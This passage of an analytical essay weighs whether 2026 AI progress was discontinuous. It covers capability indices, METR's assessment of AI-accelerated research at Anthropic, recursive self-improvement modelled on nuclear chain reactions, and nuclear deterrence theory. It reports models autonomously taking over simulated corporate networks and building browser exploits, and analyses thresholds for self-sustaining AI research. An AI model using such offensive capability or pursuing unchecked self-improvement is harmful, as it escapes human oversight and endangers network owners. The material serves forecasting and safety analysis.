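| GPT-5.5, Epoch's cyber index | 3 months (1 to 5) | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.4) | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's index | 1 point, about 1 month | 0.07 | 0.7% |

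Even the top of the widest interval is only about a ninth of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum and a ninetieth of its threshold for a large jump. But a model would have to score 136 points above Anthropic's line to be ten years ahead of it. The first atomic bomb improved on the best chemical explosive by about eleven doublings. At five points per doubling, a model that lengthened the time horizon by as much would gain about 55 points, roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and the record of November 2026, and would still be only four years ahead. The fact that Mythos Preview did not reach ten years is therefore very weak evidence that nothing unusual happened.

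#### What could have caused it

Anthropic concluded that its AI had not doubled the pace of research. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said the models of the time had not helped them much. It also surveyed technical staff, who on average thought that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. When it followed up early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself, it found that the model had contributed less than reported. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but the public cannot check them because Anthropic has shared further details of the advances only with external reviewers.

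Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely than a lasting acceleration. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. A company can't easily repeat such an increase in size every few months. Opus 4.7 appeared nine days after Mythos Preview and landed almost exactly on the old trend line, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that Mythos Preview's extra size explained its lead.

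Anthropic may also have been catching up. On Epoch's scores, its Opus 4.5 was about four points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A model that only matched the rest of the field would therefore have scored about four points above Anthropic's own trend line, which is most of the 5.8 points, though the two indices are not identical. Todd reports that outsiders converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which was on trend for the industry. He adds that this estimate was probably slightly high, because Anthropic had apparently anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the mistake distorts comparisons with other companies but does not change the five-month lead, because it stretches the gap and the slope equally.

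Catching up explains the hacking results less well, because Epoch's cyber index includes OpenAI's and Google's models, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of the whole field.

Opus 4.7's return to the old line is limited evidence that the earlier trend has resumed, because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model and a new growth rate would show up in the models that set records. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not pass Mythos Preview either. Claude Mythos 5 passed it in June, and Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained. According to Naam, METR later estimated that Anthropic's internal index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That is near the bottom of the original range, and it suggests that progress remained moderately faster after the jump.

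Across the industry the change looks smaller. The record on Epoch's index rose from 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 15 points a year. It rose about 20 points over the next year, reaching 174 with Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Stewart reports that this score was above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, but cautions that it is one data point. A new scoring method, introduced at about the same time, changed the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was five points lower, which is three or four months of progress at these rates. That gap is within the uncertainty of a single score, since Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro was nearly seven points wide.

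### Networks and conjectures

The indices moved by months in 2026, while AI did several things for the first time. A cyberattack requires finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. Epoch's report on Mythos Preview separates these two skills, and the evidence for a leap is much stronger for building exploits. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, and it succeeded twice. In a later test, Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, but it still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed those bugs.

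The evidence on finding software flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered companies up to $100 million of free use to search their own software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

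The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated computer networks without help. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small corporate network, which had weak defences. The released version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts; every other model had failed all ten. The institute's hardest network had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over this network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

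Cheaper models followed. Stewart describes an Epoch experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from published security fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than starting from nothing, but it needed no human help.

The change in mathematics was at least as striking. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is very quick to check and that brute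 force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

No earlier system had these abilities, but steady progress could still have produced them. In Epoch's formula, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving each of a hundred open problems, and that the problems have the same slope as ARC-AGI. A year's gain of 20 points multiplies the odds by about 67, which raises the chance of solving each problem to about 6% and the expected number of solutions from 0.1 to six. Nobody knows where famous conjectures fall on Epoch's scale, but under these assumptions one ordinary year of progress could take AI from having solved no famous problems to having solved several.

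A discovery can be important even if it barely moves a metric, as a result in computer science shows. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the work must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted this with a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced and the two researchers had simplified and strengthened. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that alone would save about 1% of the steps. The speedup is tiny, but the result matters because theorists had used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

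The case for a real break is stronger in hacking than in mathematics because the hacking index itself was ahead of its trend. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's score is only eight points from the outside estimate for Mythos Preview, or about half a year of progress. Over that gap, models progressed from a small, weakly defended network to the institute's hardest one. Epoch expects that wide access to such skills would force organisations to patch software much faster, so even a modest lead on an index could change how defenders have to work.

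### The price of a given score

AI differs most clearly from earlier technologies in how fast its price has fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares the thirteenfold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed benchmark score with price declines in four older technologies. It found that the cost of AI fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity.

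| Technology | Period | Price halved about every |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2021–26 | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–22 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 15 years |

In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and less than fivefold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

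Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the fall in the price of AI on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, using data from 2023 onwards. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part of the AI series is an extrapolation, and that the electricity series ends long before solar power became cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025), using different data, found that the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Even at the lower rate, it would halve about every five months, much faster than the price of DNA sequencing fell.

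None of this makes the fall in AI's price a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. AI has broken from the pace of other technologies, but its own price has fallen quickly since it was first sold. A ten-year jump on this trend would require the price to fall all at once by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

Readers of Roodman and Bye raised two objections. First, investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be due to subsidy. Second, a benchmark answer is only part of finished work. A company using AI also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the result, and those costs may be falling much more slowly.

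### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam took the second objection much further in November 2026, arguing from AI companies' internal figures that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real work. In September OpenAI had published month-by-month success rates for tasks of different lengths that its staff had given to AI, and updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. By Naam's calculation, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

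He found that the time horizons implied by the models' scores on Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was more than a hundred times too high.

Much of the gap has a known explanation. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and METR had estimated that an expert in the specific code might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' task lengths reflect expert speed, a factor of three or four remains unexplained. The AI 2027 forecasters had also warned that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly, as Naam acknowledges. The larger figure in each comparison is also an estimate. The longest task in METR's set takes about 30 hours, so the set cannot measure the strongest models well, and the rule of five points per doubling may fail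 at the top of the scale.

A fixed gap would also shift the forecasts later without changing their shape. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 15 to 18 months at recent rates. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. If that continues, some of the acceleration since 2024 is confined to the tidy, checkable tasks that benchmarks contain. Epoch suspected this limit when progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

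However, four months at one company is a short record for judging a growth rate. The tasks may also have changed. Staff who trust a model more tend to give it vaguer and harder work, so its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat even as the model improves. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but it has to choose tasks that a computer can mark.

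## Processes that sustain and speed themselves: chain reactions and AI research

The faster pace since 2024 would matter much more if AI were causing it. Progress driven by growing budgets slows when the budgets stop growing, but an AI that speeds up AI research also brings its own successors sooner. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in conditions determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing.

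### The multiplication factor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, but only some of them split other atoms. The rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, a chain started by one neutron dies out after an average total of 1 + k + k² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − k), neutrons.

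| k | Neutrons in total from one neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| above 1 | no limit until something stops the reaction |

At k = 0.999, a uranium pile multiplies each neutron from an outside source a thousandfold, but the reaction dies out once the source is removed. At k = 1.001, the reaction continues without a source. After 1,000 generations the pile has 2.7 times as many neutrons as at the start, and after 10,000 it has about 22,000 times as many.

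Fermi's group in Chicago crossed this line on 2 December 1942. They had used cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to hold down the reaction in their pile. When they pulled the last control rod out far enough, k rose to about 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes. At that rate, the reaction would have grown a billionfold in an hour, but Fermi stopped it at about half a watt.

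The reaction took two minutes to double because some neutrons were delayed. A neutron in the pile lasted about a thousandth of a second, and at k = 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,150 generations, so the reaction would have doubled in little more than a second if every neutron had been released immediately. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge late, from fragments that take roughly 13 seconds on average to release them. These raise the average length of a generation from 0.001 seconds to about 0.085, which brings the doubling time to more than a minute and a half.

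The delay protects the operators only while the reaction depends on the late neutrons. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and at 1.01 the reaction in the same pile would double about five times a second. In a bomb with k near 2 and generations lasting a hundred-millionth of a second, eighty doublings split about a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. The explosion then scatters the remaining uranium, which ends the reaction.

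### From neutrons to improvements

Yudkowsky applies k to improvements instead of neutrons, so that it measures how many further improvements each improvement to an AI leads to on average. A burst of progress fades if k is slightly below one and sustains itself if k is slightly above one. As Grace describes the analogy, adding intelligence to a pile of intelligence might do little until the pile reached a critical level, after which it would improve much faster than people had been able to build it.

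She objected that criticality explains the behaviour of a single pile, not the jump in explosives in 1945. The jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. People who vaguely remember that AI resembles nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, may therefore conclude that AI will arrive abruptly too, which the analogy doesn't support.

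Grace is right about this, so the record of explosives adds nothing to the case for a sudden takeoff. The argument about thresholds still holds because it doesn't depend on that record. A process that feeds on its own output can pass a point where it no longer needs outside help. But we can't learn from uranium whether AI research has such a point within reach. Fermi could judge how close his pile was to that point by counting neutrons as it grew, but nobody has an equally direct measurement for AI research.

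The Chicago pile also shows that crossing the threshold need not be sudden. In AI research, the counterpart of the delayed neutron is the time developers spend designing, training and testing a new model before it can help with the next one. Burtsev (2026) models such a delay mathematically in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His version of k is the research productivity gained from each step of progress, divided by the productivity lost because the next step is harder.

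Suppose a step of progress makes AI research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain remains after failed tests, human review and the work of building it into the next model. If the next step is 4% harder, the ratio of remaining gain to added difficulty is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and the feedback fades. If the company improves its testing so that 80% of the gain remains, the ratio becomes 4.8 ÷ 4, or 1.2, and the feedback amplifies itself, even though the model is no more intelligent. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips would speed up progress without changing the ratio, at least in Burtsev's simplest model.

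At a ratio of 1.2, an extra bit of progress grows by at most a fifth in each development cycle, so it takes almost four cycles to double. That is nearly two years with six-month cycles and less than eight months with two-month cycles. Extra research capacity can't make growth faster than this unless it also shortens the cycle.

In Burtsev's model, several companies can also pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone. If each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair has a ratio of 1.1. The Hiroshima bomb worked in a similar way, by firing one piece of uranium into another when neither was large enough to sustain a reaction alone.

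### Research that speeds up research

The pile's k stayed nearly constant while it ran, but AI research changes as it advances, because the easy ideas run out and the AI becomes more capable. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides AI progress into a period driven by people, a transition, and a period driven by AI. A simple model of the last period needs two assumptions. In this model, S is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and R is all the research done so far.

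- S is proportional to Rʳ. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of R.
- The amount of research done each month is proportional to S, because better software lets the same chips do more research.

S doubles when R grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the software doing the research is twice as good, so the time for a doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. This factor is 0.89 at r = 1.2 (1.78 ÷ 2) and 1.19 at r = 0.8 (2.38 ÷ 2).

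| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years | 1,023 years |

In this model, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas a neutron chain reaction below its threshold dies out. If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would shorten until infinitely many fit into about nine years. Real software could not double infinitely many times, so r would have to fall at some point.

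In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that r was probably above 1. Earlier work by Epoch AI researchers had put it at about 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden thought automated research would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but gave only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

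In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r, the returns to research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which puts r at the threshold of 1. Their survey of earlier work includes several other estimates of efficiency growth, which imply very different values of r if research effort triples every year.

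| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | all of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | all of development | 2.1 |

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this growth has made research effort increase faster than they assume, r is lower than the table shows.

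### Experiments, chips and harder ideas

All these estimates come from years in which researchers' computing power was growing fast. An automated laboratory could add researchers by running more copies of its model, but it couldn't add chips as easily, and AI research uses many chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

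If half the time in a research project goes to waiting for experiments, researchers who think infinitely fast would only double its speed. The limit is looser if they can replace some experiments with better reasoning or smaller tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, they found that the two substitute for each other well. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about leading models, they found that each is of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

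Ideas may also become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that stage can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. Some techniques also have a limit. Code that already runs at half the speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast.

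Burtsev gives an example in which progress approaches a fixed limit and each step becomes harder as the limit gets closer. If the feedback ratio starts at 1.5 and the gain from each step stays constant, the ratio falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit and to 0.75 at halfway. Research would speed itself up for a time, then need outside help again unless a new approach moved the limit.

AI progress can also sustain itself through revenue, because better models bring in money that pays for chips and data, which improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops can make acceleration self-sustaining even when software improvement alone would not. They expect large economic loops to be slower than the software loop, because companies have to build data centres and power supplies.

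Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI may become extremely good at work a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at management or medicine.

### Can AI do the research?

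The strength of the feedback depends on which parts of research AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent safety reports from AI companies, including those on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, give mixed results. Models generally did better than people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, but had low success rates on complex debugging problems. Newer models have since overtaken both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

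Research also requires ideas and the judgement to choose between them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI's ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with human ones, but also Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution. A high rating for a proposal is weak evidence that the proposed method would work.

An AI can therefore beat people at a well-defined problem and still be a poor judge of which problem to work on. In the feedback model, such an AI makes some steps of research much faster, but people still have to do the remaining steps, and their pace limits how much research as a whole speeds up.

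### METR inside Anthropic

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests like these may not show how much research AI has taken over. The best place to look is inside the companies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of a possible discontinuity, but outsiders can rarely measure it.

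The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

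METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies mainly on the 1.9-fold rise (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) in the pace of Anthropic's internal index. Different choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

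The unreleased models make a large difference. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single step at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace. METR also had scores from three later models that Anthropic trained between July and October. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

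METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the extra speed. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work by AI will soon play a larger role.

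Readers cannot check that guess properly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too. He also acknowledged that Anthropic gains commercially from keeping them secret.

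The staff's estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company's overall speedup would be smaller. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the company's work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

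Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more objective number, though it measures something less important. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity, not quality. In a July note for METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa argued that the figure still implied researchers had become more than twice as productive. For instance, if code is of little use without other work, an eightfold rise in output means that coding itself became at least 23 times as fast, freeing a great deal of time for other work. Other researchers at METR disagreed with him.

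METR found no obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power that looked likely to stop progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it learned more. It also noted that the index favours easily checked tasks, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

#### Warning levels for automated research

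In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

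Google DeepMind has warning levels for both automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, notes that the documentation for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that the company would report a crossing before the end of 2027. The "not reached" results don't include a rate of progress to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic, so they don't show whether the two companies are moving at different speeds.

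### A faster trend and a self-sustaining one

Anthropic's doubled pace is good evidence of a faster trend at one company, and reasonable evidence that AI causes much of the speedup. It does not show whether progress has become self-sustaining.

People use "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for such feedback, in very different ways. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham found that some writers apply it to any use of AI to help improve AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause accelerating growth or for research done without people. On the broadest definition, a company could have recursive self-improvement without making faster progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be only enough to maintain the old pace.

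Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stopped growing. METR found that the computing power used for training had not begun to grow faster, but this doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating if that computing power stopped growing.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. With k at 0.5, each improvement people make leads to one more in total, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without feedback. Progress would still fade if people stopped contributing.

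Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to the threshold by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and the effect of capability on research. The threshold is a product of 1. They estimate that the first quantity is about 1, and that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch index. To reach the threshold, each point on the index therefore has to make AI research 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold.

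By these figures, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be. In the simplest version of the model, feedback that strong would eventually make software progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be with no feedback, which is more than enough to explain what METR found.

The conclusion is sensitive to how fast software efficiency is growing. If it is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their survey, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency is growing only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to more than 18%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, and it depends on how well engineers can judge their own productivity.

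The evidence therefore suggests that feedback is strong but still below the threshold, though it does not rule out that Anthropic has already crossed it. In Burtsev's analysis, a crossing would be hard to see because the growth caused by feedback is close to zero just above the threshold and increases smoothly. For several development cycles, the capability index would look much as it would under ordinary rapid progress.

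## Whether nuclear weapons changed the rules of international politics

A regime change happens when an outcome such as military victory stops being possible. It does not depend on how abruptly a technology's metrics rise. An army that becomes able to destroy twice as much as before may win its wars sooner, but victory is still possible, so the regime has not changed.

Greater destructive power does not by itself show that the rules of international politics changed. *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021) distinguishes the damage a nuclear war would do from the effect of that danger on how states behave. Hardly anyone disputes that a war fought with thousands of hydrogen bombs could end civilisation, which no earlier war could have done. But scholars have argued since 1945 about whether the danger changed what governments do.

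### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Blackett's arithmetic

On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers burned a larger area of Tokyo than the atomic bomb destroyed in Hiroshima five months later.

| | Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | about 280 | 1 |
| Weight of bombs | about 1,700 tons | about 4 tons |
| Area destroyed | about 16 square miles | just under 5 square miles |
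| Deaths | roughly 80,000 to 100,000 | roughly 70,000 to 80,000 at first, perhaps 140,000 by the end of the year |

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the air war, estimated that 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same physical damage to Hiroshima. Some American air force officers said publicly that two days of routine bombing could have done it. But the atomic bomb let one aircraft do what had required hundreds, so an air force with plenty of atomic bombs could destroy dozens of cities in the time ordinary bombing had taken to burn one.

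In 1948 the British physicist Patrick Blackett published a book arguing that atomic bombs would not quickly decide a war between great powers. *Studies of War* (Blackett, 1962) reprints an article that summarises some of its main points. He compared atomic bombs with the ordinary bombing of Germany, where the Allies had dropped more than a million tons and bombing alone had not defeated the country. If one Hiroshima bomb is equivalent to 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, a million tons is equivalent to about 480 Hiroshima bombs. The United States had about fifty atomic bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet Union was far larger than Germany.

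Torrey (1949), in *Letters on Blackett's book*, points out how widely estimates varied of the number of atomic bombs needed to defeat the Soviet Union. Blackett thought it would take thousands, while William Laurence, who had won a Pulitzer Prize for his reporting on the bomb, thought fifty would be enough. Part of the difference lies in what people think it takes to defeat a country. Germany had years to repair its factories and move them out of the cities, but a country that lost fifty cities in a week would not have that time. *The Bomb and Blackett*, a hostile review, accused Blackett of letting his political sympathies warp his reasoning, but his politics have no bearing on his arithmetic, which was reasonable for the bombs of 1948.

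The hydrogen bomb made that arithmetic obsolete within four years. The area a blast flattens grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield. A ten-megaton bomb has about 670 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so it flattens about 76 times the area, or about 360 square miles. By this rough measure, six such bombs would match the million tons dropped on Germany, and forty would match 3,000 Hiroshima bombs.

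### Why two secure arsenals should rule out victory

The idea that nuclear weapons would prevent war is older than the hydrogen bomb. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, traces it to the economist Jacob Viner, who suggested in November 1945 that leaders might become determined to avoid a war if everyone recognised it could bring atomic attacks. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of the American military had so far been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

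The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis developed this into the theory of the nuclear revolution, which Jervis set out most fully in a book of 1989. Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, introduced a discussion of that book thirty years later, in which Jervis replied to his critics. The theory runs as follows:

1. Each side has a secure second strike, meaning that it could absorb a nuclear first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return.
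2. Neither side can therefore win an all-out war, even if it has more weapons and fires first.
3. A conventional war between them might turn nuclear although nobody wanted it to, so they avoid that too.
4. Extra weapons cannot bring victory, which makes arms races pointless. Allies and strategic territory also matter less, because they cannot change the result and long-range missiles do not need foreign bases.
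5. Disputes turn on which side will run greater risks. The side defending what it already has usually cares more, so challenges tend to fail and governments learn not to make them.

Jervis concluded that the superpowers would stay at peace and have few crises, and that the outcome of a dispute would depend little on who had more weapons. Waltz extended the argument to other countries. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he thought nuclear weapons made all states cautious, especially weak ones, and that Iraq would behave more carefully with them than without.

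The hardest step to justify is the one from deterring nuclear war to deterring conventional war. If both governments were certain that a conventional war would stay conventional, they could fight one without fear of annihilation. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem, now known as the stability-instability paradox, in which both sides are freer to start a smaller war when it is less likely to turn nuclear. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping similarly warned that conventional war remained possible because perhaps nobody would dare to use nuclear weapons.

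Jervis argued that nobody could be certain a war would not escalate. Officers might misread an order or act without one, and a government that was losing might fire a few weapons in desperation. Even a small chance of escalation is a strong deterrent when it could destroy the country.

No one had a convincing plan for stopping a nuclear war halfway, either. Gavin describes a memo that the strategist Thomas Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States had to use nuclear weapons, it should choose targets for the message their destruction would send to Moscow rather than for their military value. An adviser noted that the memo had made a deep impression on Kennedy. But Soviet leaders under nuclear attack could easily have misread the message and would have had a strong reason to fire their own weapons before losing them.

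#### How many weapons have to survive

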